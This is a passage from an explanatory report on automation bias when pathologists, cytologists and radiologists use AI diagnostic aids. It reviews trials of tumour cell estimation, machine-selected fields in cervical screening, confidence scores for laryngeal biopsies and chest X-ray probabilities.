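The researchers measured the estimates' average distance from the true percentage and whether each estimate fell on the same side of 25% as the truth. They took the true percentages from the cell annotations in the public collections. On the second measure, a consultation is negative if the pathologist moves an estimate from the correct side of 25% to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also lies. It is positive if correct advice moves a wrong initial estimate to the correct side.

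| | Without countdown | With countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, unassisted (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Mean error, assisted (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in the negative consultations (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |

The average error was significantly lower with the AI. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since pathologists always did the assisted round second. The improvement was 3.1 points under the countdown and 1.8 without it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

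Around the threshold, there were 38 negative consultations and 29 positive ones. Two invented patches show how negative consultations can outnumber positive ones while the average error falls. In both, the expert moves their estimate about 44% of the way towards the AI's.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True percentage | 70 | 15 |
| Expert's initial estimate | 40 | 20 |
| AI's estimate | 80 | 50 |
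| Expert's final estimate | 58 | 33 |
| Error before and after | 30, then 12 | 5, then 18 |
| Side of the 25% threshold | right, then right | right, then wrong |

The mean error falls from 17.5 to 15 points, but the expert loses a correct classification. The improvement on patch 1 is larger, but the estimate stays far above 25%, so its classification doesn't change. In the experiment, too, the final estimates were often far from the truth when a correct classification was lost. In the 38 negative consultations, they were off by 23.6 points on average, about twice the usual assisted error.

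Both scores matter to patients. Laboratories use the threshold to decide whether they can trust a negative test result. They also use the percentage to interpret positive results, because they have to compare the share of DNA that carries a mutation with the share of cells that are tumour cells. Dufraing and colleagues warn that overestimating the percentage can make it look as if only some of the tumour cells carry the mutation.

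The counts of 38 and 29 are weak evidence of net harm at the threshold. If both kinds of change were equally likely, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The counts also include only changes towards the AI. They leave out experts who moved to the correct side of the threshold against its advice, so they don't measure the overall change in correct classifications. A test with a different minimum tumour cell percentage would produce different counts from the same estimates.

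### What the 7% counts

Rosbach and colleagues reported an automation bias rate of about 7%, which they calculated by dividing the 38 negative consultations by all 560 assisted estimates. The 560 include every estimate for which a negative consultation was impossible, either because the AI was on the right side of the threshold or because the expert's initial estimate was already on the wrong side.

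*Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026), an opinion article by the chief medical officer of a pathology software company, misreads the 7% figure as 7 of every 100 cases in which the pathologist had initially been right. The rate among those cases must be higher than 7%, because they are only part of the 560. To measure how often a wrong output overturns a right answer, one would have to count only cases in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

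The papers do not give that number, but the design limits it. All 28 participants saw the same AI estimate for a given patch, so each patch on which the AI was on the wrong side could produce at most 28 negative consultations.

| Patches with the AI on the wrong side | Most possible opportunities | 38 as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 45% |
| 5 | 140 | 27% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% |

Ten is probably too many, because the algorithm detected cells very accurately in about half of the 20 patches. The shares are also minimums, because some experts would have started on the wrong side. So when a wrong output contradicted a correct initial estimate, the final estimate probably ended up on the wrong side at least one time in seven, and perhaps much more often.

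The AI may not have caused all of those changes. As in the lung trial, changes against the AI's advice would show how much of this is ordinary inconsistency. Some experts must have started on the same side of 25% as the AI, and any who then crossed to the other side moved against its advice. If these experts crossed nearly as often as those who started on the opposite side from the AI, ordinary inconsistency could explain many of the 38 changes. The researchers published the participants' data, so others could count these crossings.

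Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the range of 6% to 11% that they draw from *Automation bias*, a review of medical decision support by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011). They take this as a sign that the bias is similar across medical specialties. But such rates also depend on how often the software was wrong, so similar rates need not mean that the doctors were equally easy to mislead.

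### Time pressure, experience and confidence

With the countdown running, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the experts' own estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The 0-to-1 measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54, which was statistically significant. Hurried experts probably leaned more on the AI, but their own estimates may also be less repeatable, which alone would raise the AI's fitted weight.

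The number of negative consultations was the same with and without the countdown, but the errors in them were about eight points larger with it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. But each average comes from 19 estimates that vary widely (the standard deviations are 17 and 21 points), so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. A countdown on each image is also an artificial form of pressure, as the researchers acknowledge. In a hospital, the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, and a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult one.

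More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up across four experience bands, a total of 0.18 from under five years to more than 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band. Lower reliance is useful only if the advice is bad, and this analysis did not separate good advice from bad.

In two other experiments, experience did help people resist wrong advice. In the mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists the most. They had started at almost the same level as the most experienced. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared accuracy in a radiography experiment before and after AI feedback. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback, nearly the same as the 13.4 for all participants, so experience did not seem to reduce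 the benefit of correct advice. But students lost 9.6 points from incorrect feedback, twice the overall loss of 4.8. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues found that less experienced pathologists reading laryngeal biopsies also tended to ignore the low confidence scores that could have warned them.

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each estimate, and the average rose from 3.30 unassisted to 3.64 with the AI. People who were more confident in their unassisted estimate relied on the AI slightly less, a result of borderline statistical significance. But reliance was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the assisted estimate. Participants gave that rating after settling on an answer, so agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, rather than confidence leading them to rely on it.

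### When the expert and the algorithm make the same mistake

A negative consultation starts from a correct initial estimate, so the 7% leaves out cases in which the expert and the AI are both wrong and the AI seems to confirm the mistake. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, call this false confirmation. The paper's design, participant numbers and several of its results match those of the experiment described above, so it is almost certainly a further analysis of the same data rather than independent evidence.

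The researchers selected estimates that were more than five points off both before and after assistance. In 78 of them, the AI erred in the same direction as the expert and was within 15 points of the expert's initial estimate. They compared these with 139 in which the AI's estimate was more than 15 points from the expert's.

| | AI close to the expert's wrong estimate | AI far from it |
|---|---|---|
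| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the expert's initial estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The difference in weights is not firm evidence for Rosbach and colleagues' claim that the experts gave more weight to advice that agreed with them. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to determine by regression which one the final answer followed. The uncertainty around the weight of 0.60 runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.93, which easily includes the other weight, 0.43. Selecting only the cases that ended in error also makes it impossible to say how often an expert in this position notices the mistake.

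More worryingly, the experts were wrong in both groups but rated their confidence higher when the AI was wrong in the same way. Part of this difference may come from the images, since patches on which people and software roughly agree may look more straightforward. It is also reasonable to feel surer when an independent second opinion agrees, but agreement is misleading when the same tissue features cause both the pathologist and the algorithm to err.

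The paper also reports that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, rather than strengthening it as hypothesised. For each point of difference between the AI's estimate and the expert's initial one, the final estimate lay 0.65 points from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points with it. But an expert who always gave the AI a weight of 0.35, whether or not it agreed with them, would also finish 0.65 points away for each point of difference. Raising that weight to 0.44 in every case would reduce the distance to 0.56. The result may therefore reflect only the greater reliance on the AI under time pressure.

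In an experiment by Rikard Rosenbacke that Rosbach and colleagues cite, physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of them revised a wrong judgement after the AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two thirds of all the errors. Many of these physicians would have been wrong without the AI too, so false confirmation caused fewer than two thirds of the errors. But it can remove the doubt that would have made a pathologist look again or ask a colleague.

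### Remedies tested and untested

None of the three papers tested a way to reduce these effects. The experiments that have tried come from outside pathology.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate and serious errors. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The ratings were averages of assessments by three other language models. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

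The improvement is encouraging, but the rating gave physicians information about the particular case as well as a reminder to be careful. A pathology laboratory would need a similarly informative check on its own algorithm. Three programs trained on similar slides might all miscount the same tissue and rate the wrong count as reliable.

Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by requiring them to commit to an answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reviews the evidence. In experiments with one-off decisions, forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three versions of it did not reduce bias in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In five experiments with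 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task oneself. Checking coloured dots might take less effort than counting the cells on a patch with a few dozen, but checking them properly on a patch with thousands would mean counting the cells anyway.

The rest is advice. Rosbach and colleagues call for training and careful system design, and for experiments with cognitive forcing under time pressure. Casu recommends five measures:

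- showing which parts of the slide led to the output
- having pathologists record their own assessment before they see it
- presenting outputs as "for review" and making their uncertainty visible
- training people on cases where the AI is wrong
- keeping track of disagreements and who turned out to be right

Whether or not recording an assessment first reduces bias, it gives the laboratory the earlier answer it needs to identify negative consultations. But it may do little against false confirmation, since a pathologist who has just committed to a wrong estimate could find the AI's agreement even more reassuring. The value of showing where an output came from is also uncertain. Rosbach's participants could see example cells and the coloured dots, and their estimates still moved towards bad advice. No group worked without these explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped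 or, as the researchers suspect, increased trust in the AI.

Dufraing and colleagues, a panel of ten pathologists, recommended that pathologists estimate the percentage to the nearest 10%, with or without software, rather than only state whether a sample is above or below the minimum the test needs. They also recommended discussing samples close to the minimum with the molecular laboratory. If a test finds no mutation in a sample below the minimum, the report should warn that the result may be a false negative. But if an algorithm has led the pathologist to record 33% for a sample with 15% tumour cells, and the test needs 25%, the report will not include that warning.

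## Cervical smears: reading only the fields a machine selects

In the liver experiment, pathologists chose the patches of tissue the model analysed. Cervical screening often works the other way round. A machine scans the slide and selects the parts a person will look at. This saves a lot of searching, but the person may never see cells the machine left out.

A cervical smear, or Pap test, checks for abnormal cells that could turn into cancer. A nurse or doctor collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory puts roughly 5,000 to 100,000 of them on a slide. Traditionally, a cytologist (a specialist in examining loose cells) searches the whole slide under a microscope and passes anything abnormal to a pathologist. Most slides are normal, so much of the job is staying alert for a few abnormal cells among thousands of ordinary ones.

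### How much of the slide the reader sees

Some software marks the slide but leaves all of it in view, as the heatmaps in Antwerp do, so a pathologist can still find a tumour that the software left unmarked. Seeing the whole slide doesn't guarantee that they will find it, though, and pathologists reading lymph nodes have overlooked tumour even when software had outlined it.

Two older systems for cervical slides show the cytologist much less. The ThinPrep Imaging System selects 22 fields of view on each slide and FocalPoint selects 10, and a motorised microscope moves from one to the next. The cytologist searches the rest of the slide only if something in those fields looks abnormal. FocalPoint also classifies up to a quarter of slides as needing "no further review", and a laboratory could report these as normal without anyone reading them.

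Genius, a newer system made by Hologic, displays a gallery of selected cells next to an image of the whole slide. Readers don't have to look beyond the gallery, although Hologic (2023) tells them in its instructions for use that they can always move and zoom through the whole image.

### How selection leads to a missed diagnosis

Suppose a slide has a few abnormal cells near one edge, and the software ranks them too low to include them in any selected field. The cytologist correctly judges every selected field to be normal, has no reason to search further and reports the slide as negative. The cytologist cannot override the software's mistake, because the software shows no mark, label or score for those cells that could be rejected.

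The sensitivity of the pair therefore depends on three quantities:

sensitivity = s × r + (1 − s) × e

Here s is the share of abnormal slides on which the selection includes abnormal cells, and r is the share of those slides that the reader recognises as abnormal. e is the share of the remaining slides on which the reader finds the abnormality by looking outside the selected fields. If readers look only at the selected fields, e is zero and sensitivity cannot exceed s, however skilled they are.

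Selection can still help cytologists catch more abnormal slides, provided they recognise abnormal cells more reliably when they don't have to search for them. Suppose cytologists who search whole slides catch 800 of 1,000 abnormal ones. If a machine shows them abnormal cells from only 970 of those slides, they can't catch the other 30. They would catch about 825 if they recognised 85% of the 970, but only 776 if they recognised 80%.

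### The MAVARIC trial

A large British trial, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), found that they did not. It tested the two older systems on slides collected from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. The laboratory read 24,566 slides manually only. It read the other 48,271 twice, first with the machine-selected fields and then manually in full, and the worse of the two results determined the woman's care. The manual-only group helped keep cytologists from knowing which slides had already had a machine-assisted reading.

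The reference standard was a biopsy showing precancerous changes of grade 2 or worse, the level at which doctors treat. A reading counted as positive if it would have led to colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. Among 707 women with such changes, manual reading was positive in 660 and machine-assisted reading in 608. The sensitivity of machine-assisted reading relative to manual reading was therefore 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). For changes of grade 3 or worse, it was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99).

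Machine-assisted reading was slightly more specific than manual reading, at 97.3% against 96.8%, a ratio of 1.006. Manual reading found 52 more women who needed treatment but also produced 260 more false positives. The trial could not measure the true sensitivity of either method, because women with two negative readings generally had no biopsy.

Manual reading caught 83 cases that machine-assisted reading missed, and the reverse happened in 31. Three reviewers re-examined the selected fields for 61 of the 83. In 46, the fields contained abnormal cells that the cytologist had overlooked or misjudged. In the other 15, the reviewers found no abnormal cells in the fields, or FocalPoint had classed the slide as needing no further review. If the same proportions held for all 83, selection would account for about 20 misses, fewer than half of the net shortfall of 52, which suggests that the main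 problem in the formula was r rather than s.

Every slide in the reviewers' set came from a woman with disease, which gave them reason to look closely. They may therefore have missed less than a cytologist would in routine work, where some of the 46 might have been very difficult to recognise.

Restricted viewing may also have caused some of the recognition errors. The reviewers looked for an explanation for 39 of them. In seven, the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field. A cytologist who moves across a whole slide overlaps the views, so a cell at the edge of one appears nearer the middle of the next. In nine others, the fields contained few cells, and the cytologist could not easily compare them with the rest of the slide.

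Some staff also found machine-assisted reading more monotonous, which Kitchener and colleagues suggest could have made them less vigilant. Staff also worked faster, reading 19 or 20 slides an hour instead of eight or nine. Removing the search did not reduce lapses overall, although the trial can't show whether boredom, speed or the narrow view was responsible.

Leaving unread the slides that the software set aside would have missed surprisingly few cases. FocalPoint put about 22% of its slides in the "no further review" category, which included only 10 of the 321 cases of grade 2 or worse in that analysis. Among routine screening samples, the category included two of 222 such cases. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing machine-assisted reading but thought this use of the software deserved further study.

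All the readings took place in one laboratory, and other evaluations were more favourable. In Scotland, six laboratories randomly allocated about 110,000 samples to manual reading or the ThinPrep Imaging System and reported high-grade abnormalities at similar rates, 1.38% and 1.45%. But the laboratories counted abnormal slides rather than biopsy-confirmed disease and read each slide by only one method, so the study was a weaker test of what each method missed.

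### Genius: a gallery beside the whole slide

The FDA authorised Genius in 2024, in a different category from software that assists the reading of tissue slides. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a gallery of five rows, each with six images of cells or cell clusters and six more on request. The first four rows prioritise abnormal cells, and the last shows any infectious organisms. Readers must review the entire gallery. If they are uncertain, they must examine the glass slide under a microscope, but this safeguard does little when they see only normal cells in the gallery and have no reason for doubt.

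Hologic tested the selection on 30 abnormal slides, scanning each nine times. Three cytologists found at least one abnormal image in every gallery of selected images. With only 30 slides, though, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. The repeated scans show that the selection is consistent on the same slides, but they don't show how well it would work on others.

The main reader study used 1,994 slides from four US laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams of one cytologist and one pathologist read all the local slides manually, then with the ThinPrep Imaging System and finally with Genius, with at least 14 days between rounds. A panel of other cytologists and pathologists set the reference standard. The table shows how well the teams identified cancer or high-grade squamous intraepithelial lesions (HSIL), the most serious precancerous category for the flat cells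 of the cervix.

| Laboratory | Sensitivity, manual | Sensitivity, Genius | Specificity, manual | Specificity, Genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 79.4% | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 77.5% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 83.8% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 86.7% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| All | 74.0% | 81.5% | 97.2% | 94.8% |

The overall gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but results varied greatly between laboratories. Laboratory 3 contributed 60 of the 64 additional correct readings. Its teams had rarely called a slide high-grade when reading manually, and with Genius their results moved close to everyone else's. Laboratory 2 started with the highest sensitivity and lost ten percentage points without gaining any specificity. At the remaining laboratories, correct readings rose from 322 to 349 of 423, so the benefit wasn't confined to laboratory 3.

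This measure of sensitivity also includes grading errors. A team that called an HSIL slide mildly abnormal was marked wrong, even though the woman would normally have had some follow-up. Calling the slide normal is a more serious error, and Genius did not make it less common for HSIL slides. Of 762 readings of slides that the panel had graded HSIL, teams called 23 normal with the microscope and 23 normal with Genius. Only one was in both groups. Genius therefore seems to have avoided 22 misses and introduced 22 others, although some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings.

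Across all grades, the number of abnormal slides read as normal fell from 210 to 177 of 2,127, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Among cancers, it rose from one to four of 96, too few to interpret. The FDA summary does not report how many of the missed slides had abnormal cells in the gallery, so it is unclear whether the machine failed to select those cells or the readers failed to recognize them.

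The fixed order of the rounds is another difficulty. Over the three rounds, sensitivity for HSIL or cancer rose from 74.0% to 77.9% to 81.5%, while specificity fell from 97.2% to 96.6% to 94.8%. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, far more than in routine screening. Teams that noticed this could have become more willing to call a slide high-grade with each round, whatever equipment they used. That might also help explain why the ThinPrep Imaging System outperformed manual reading here, although machine-assisted reading that included it did worse than manual reading in Manchester.

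### Genius in routine screening

The largest evaluation in routine use comes from a laboratory in Dallas that introduced Genius in August 2024. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 512,177 cases from before and after the change. The average cases per cytologist rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day, and the average time to report a negative result fell from 79 hours to 65. These are substantial benefits for a laboratory short of cytologists.

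The share of negative results fell from 93.8% to 91.8%. The researchers, one of whom works for Hologic, interpret this as better detection of disease, but more than half of the fall came from a rise in slides with atypical cells of uncertain significance. High-grade findings rose only from 0.5% to 0.6%. The study had no biopsy results to show whether the additional findings were real disease or false alarms, and the researchers acknowledge that a learning curve may explain some of them. They also cite a retrospective study of 596 cases by Doxtader and colleagues, which did use biopsies and found Genius improved detection of severe disease.

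Laboratory statistics are especially poor at revealing missed abnormalities, because each one is counted as a negative result. For quality control, the Dallas laboratory rescreens about one case in eight by searching the whole glass slide under a microscope. Comparing those results with the original gallery readings would give some idea of how often Genius readers miss an abnormality.

*Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (2026) summarises a smaller validation at another US institution, which reported a sensitivity of 98.2% to 100% on 890 smears. Readers took 37 to 77 seconds per slide, compared with three to five minutes on an earlier Hologic system. But the study counted a case as concordant if at least two of three pathologists agreed, so a single pathologist's miss could go uncounted.

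In England, laboratories first test samples for human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, and examine cells only from women who test positive. The Institute of Biomedical Science describes a model of how Genius would affect staffing in that programme. The model assumes that Genius and manual microscopy are equally accurate, so it provides no evidence on whether they are.

US rules limit a cytologist to 100 full manual slide reviews in a working day of at least eight hours. A Genius case counts as half a slide, so the limit is 200 cases. At that limit, an eight-hour day allows an average of 2.4 minutes per case. A case still counts as half a slide if the cytologist searches the whole digital image, so a busy cytologist has little incentive to look beyond the gallery.

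### Separating the algorithm from the restricted view

A cytologist who uses Genius instead of a microscope looks at a screen, receives the algorithm's suggestions and sees less of the slide. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers could have the same cytologists read the same scans in four ways, in random order and with a washout period between readings.

| Reading | Algorithm's selections | Rest of the slide |
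|---|---|---|
| Full search | Hidden | Reader searches all of it |
| Marked slide | Marked on the slide | Reader searches all of it |
| Gallery with access | Shown in a gallery | Reader may open it |
| Gallery alone | Shown in a gallery | Unavailable |

Comparing the full search with the marked slide would show what the algorithm's suggestions contribute when the reader still sees everything. Comparing the marked slide with the gallery alone would show how much restricting the reader to the same selections helps or harms diagnosis. Comparing the two gallery conditions would show whether access to the rest of the slide corrects any diagnoses.

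A full search takes longer, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with equal time per slide. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of reading faster for the effect of seeing less of the slide. Genius already stores the whole image with the gallery, so they could set up all four conditions without rescanning the slides.

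## Laryngeal biopsies: showing the algorithm's confidence

In the cervical systems, nothing on the screen warns a cytologist that the machine may have left out abnormal cells. Some software for tissue slides shows a confidence score with its predictions, which should help pathologists decide which ones to check most carefully. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues tested a program with such a score on biopsies of the larynx, or voice box. Pathologists missed fewer cancers with the program, but they also accepted some wrong predictions that had a low score. The experiment can't show whether the score itself helped.

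### Four diagnoses on one scale

The lining of the larynx can become cancerous in stages. Pathologists sort biopsies into four classes: no dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia and invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that may turn into cancer, and a carcinoma is invasive once it has grown into the tissue below the lining. No antibody stain helps separate these classes, so pathologists rely on how the cells look, and they often disagree. A missed carcinoma delays treatment, and longer delays are associated with worse survival.

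The researchers had trained their model on 1,949 slides from one Paris hospital. The test set had 115 biopsies from the same hospital, 39 of them carcinomas. Two head and neck experts set the reference standard by reading the slides independently and then discussing their disagreements. Eight other pathologists, from several French hospitals, read all 115 slides with and without the model, for a total of 920 readings under each condition. Three were head and neck specialists and two had only recently qualified. Each was randomly assigned to start with or without the model and waited at least two weeks before switching.

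In the assisted reading, the screen showed the predicted class, a confidence score as a percentage and a label marking the score as high or low. Pathologists could also switch on a heatmap.

### What the percentage measured

The score is the gap between the model's two highest class probabilities. If the model gives 0.55 to high-grade dysplasia, 0.35 to carcinoma and 0.10 to the other two classes together, the score is 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20, and the screen shows 20%. A pathologist could easily read that as a 20% chance that the prediction is right, when the chance is actually 55% if the model's probabilities are accurate.

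The gap doesn't determine that chance either. With four classes, several quite different sets of probabilities give the same score.

| Probabilities of the four classes | Score | Chance of being right, if the probabilities are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0 | 20% | 55% |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 20% | 40% |

In general, when the gap is g, the top probability can be anywhere from (1 + 3g)/4 to (1 + g)/2. The score also doesn't show which class came second. When the algorithm predicts low-grade dysplasia, a close second place for carcinoma matters much more to the patient than one for normal tissue.

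The underlying probabilities may also be inaccurate. The model's last layer produces an estimated risk for each of the four diagnoses, and a standard formula called softmax converts these risks into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers may still be too high or too low, and checking whether they are calibrated requires comparing them with how often the predictions were right.

An uncalibrated score can still separate doubtful predictions from safe ones well. *When Foundation Models Disagree* (2026) makes this distinction for a different signal, the disagreement between models that encode the same slide in different ways. Disagreement is a strong sign that a slide's prediction is risky, but a laboratory that wants literal probabilities may still need to calibrate it. According to the same paper, a single model with a biased or incomplete picture of the slide can be self-consistent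 and overconfident. The gap between two of that model's own probabilities would not reveal this overconfidence.

### Better agreement and fewer missed carcinomas

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues measured agreement with the reference standard by linearly weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average distance between the diagnoses) / (average distance expected by chance)

Distance is the number of steps on the four-class scale. Labeling a carcinoma as high-grade dysplasia is one step off, and labeling it as normal is three. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

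The model alone scored 0.675. Pathologists averaged about the same without it and 0.73 with it, which for this mix of slides corresponds to a fall from roughly 41 to 34 steps of error per 100 slides. The weakest pathologists gained most. Individual scores ranged from 0.576 to 0.742 without the model and from 0.698 to 0.767 with it.

Agreement among the pathologists rose further, from 0.616 to 0.736. This is welcome if a patient's diagnosis would otherwise depend on who read the slide. But eight pathologists who see the same prediction will tend to agree more even when it is wrong, so the rise in agreement with the reference is stronger evidence that diagnosis improved.

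Accuracy in telling carcinoma from everything else improved from 0.902 to 0.927. The p-value was 0.041, but the researchers used one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement. A conventional two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the evidence for this gain is weaker than the paper's wording suggests.

The share of slides that pathologists placed in the right class varied greatly between classes.

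| Reference diagnosis | Model alone | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dysplasia | 68.0% | 55.0% | 69.5% |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 54.5% | 44.9% | 44.3% |
| High-grade dysplasia | 41.4% | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 84.6% | 82.7% | 88.8% |

Across all four classes, these figures imply that the model and the unassisted pathologists each chose the right class about 64% of the time, and the assisted pathologists about 69%. The model was much worse than the pathologists on high-grade dysplasia, but its errors did not lower their accuracy, so they clearly did not follow it blindly. They also did not gain its advantage on low-grade dysplasia.

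### The carcinomas they still missed

Eight pathologists each read the 39 carcinomas, for a total of 312 readings. Unassisted pathologists missed the carcinoma in about 54 of these readings, and assisted pathologists missed it in 35. The model alone missed six carcinomas, and all six predictions had a low confidence score.

| | Readings | Missed with assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Model missed the carcinoma (6 slides) | 48 | 19 |
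| Model recognised the carcinoma (33 slides) | 264 | 16 |

Assisted pathologists found the carcinoma in 94% of readings when the model was right and 60% when it was wrong. Much of that difference comes from how hard the slides were to read. Of the six slides the model got wrong, some showed tissue cut at an angle, one had crushed tissue, and in another the carcinoma lay beneath a normal surface. Assisted pathologists missed the carcinoma in 19 readings of these slides, and in 14 of them the same pathologist had also missed it without the model.

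In the other five readings, spread over four slides, the pathologist had diagnosed the carcinoma unassisted but missed it when shown the wrong prediction. These five are the study's evidence of harm from over-reliance. As in the lung trial, the readings took place weeks apart, so some of the five may reflect ordinary inconsistency. Some pathologists may also have gone from missing the carcinoma to diagnosing it on these slides, so the net loss was at most five readings. The gains from the model's correct predictions outweighed this loss. By the break-even formula that uses gains and losses separately, a model with effects of this size would raise sensitivity if it recognised more than about 53% of carcinomas, and this one recognised 85%.

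Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced pathologists did not take the low scores into account. Two of them, one recently qualified and one without a head and neck specialty, followed predictions of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue on slides that contained carcinoma. One specialist accepted a prediction of high-grade dysplasia, and another rejected a prediction of low-grade dysplasia but diagnosed high-grade dysplasia instead of carcinoma.

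This is weak evidence for a claim about experience. The specialist who accepted "high-grade" ended closer to the correct diagnosis partly because the model's answer was closer. The pathologists recorded only a diagnosis, so nobody knows whether they overlooked the score or noticed it, looked again and still saw no carcinoma.

In the other 16 readings that missed a carcinoma, the model was right. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues describe 15 of them. In all 15, the pathologist overrode the model's correct prediction of carcinoma and diagnosed high-grade dysplasia, and in 12 the model's confidence score was high. Pathologists therefore missed three times as many carcinomas when they overrode correct advice as they did because of wrong advice (15 versus 5), though some of those who overrode the model would also have missed the carcinoma without it.

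Doctors in other fields also reject correct advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists adopted the AI's correct answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where it could have corrected them. This caution also protected them from most of the AI's errors, since they kept their own correct answer in 487 of 569 cases where the AI was wrong.

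### Separating the score from the prediction

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues found the benefit mostly on slides with high-confidence predictions, where agreement with the reference rose from 0.731 to 0.809. On slides with low-confidence predictions, it rose only from 0.522 to 0.533. The researchers take this as a sign that the confidence score guided the pathologists.

Pathologists would gain more from the model's high-confidence answers even if they ignored the score. Suppose that they adopt the model's answer in half of the cases where it differs from theirs, whatever the score, and that one of the two answers is always right. In 100 high-confidence disagreements, the model might be right 80 times. Adopting half of its answers would then, on average, correct 40 diagnoses and spoil 10, a net gain of 30. In 100 low-confidence disagreements, the model might be right only 50 times. Adopting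 half of its answers would then correct 25 diagnoses and spoil 25, for no net gain.

The pathologists may well have used the score, but this experiment can't show whether they did, because every assisted reading included it. No group saw only the prediction and heatmap. With such a group, the researchers could have checked whether the score made pathologists reject more of the incorrect low-confidence predictions and accept more of the correct high-confidence ones.

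*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports a newer experiment, a randomised crossover in which pathologists read breast tissue with and without a display of the model's probability score and a confidence heatmap. With the display, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 0.885 to 0.951, and average reading time fell from 158 to 133 seconds. The display as a whole was clearly useful, but it is again unknown how much of the gain came from the probability and how much from the prediction or the heatmap.

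### How radiologists combined a probability with their own reading

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on how radiologists use the probabilities an algorithm displays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 180 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without these probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They gave their own probability for each finding. The reference standard combined the judgements of five chest specialists.

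The algorithm was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists, but on average its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists did pay attention to the probabilities, since their own estimates moved significantly towards the algorithm's. Their diagnoses got better when the algorithm's probability was close to 0 or 1 and worse when it was in between. The clinical history, which the algorithm did not have, did improve their diagnoses.

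Extra information should never make a decision worse on average if the reader combines it correctly with what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for errors in how radiologists combined the algorithm's output with their own reading. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the output too little weight compared with their own reading and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

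A hypothetical example shows how the two errors combine. Suppose 10% of X-rays show a certain finding. For an ambiguous shadow, a radiologist estimates the probability of the finding at 30%, and the algorithm estimates it at 40%. The calculation is easier in odds.

- The radiologist's odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43.
- The algorithm's odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. The odds before anyone looks at the image are 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, so the algorithm has raised them by a factor of 6.
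- If the two judgements were independent, the radiologist should multiply 0.43 by 6, which gives 2.57, or a probability of 72%.
- A radiologist who gives the algorithm half its proper weight multiplies by the square root of 6 instead. That gives 1.05, or 51%.

But suppose the algorithm was reacting to the same shadow and provided no new information. The right answer would still be 30%. The radiologist has turned two doubtful readings into a positive diagnosis by counting the shadow twice, despite underweighting the algorithm.

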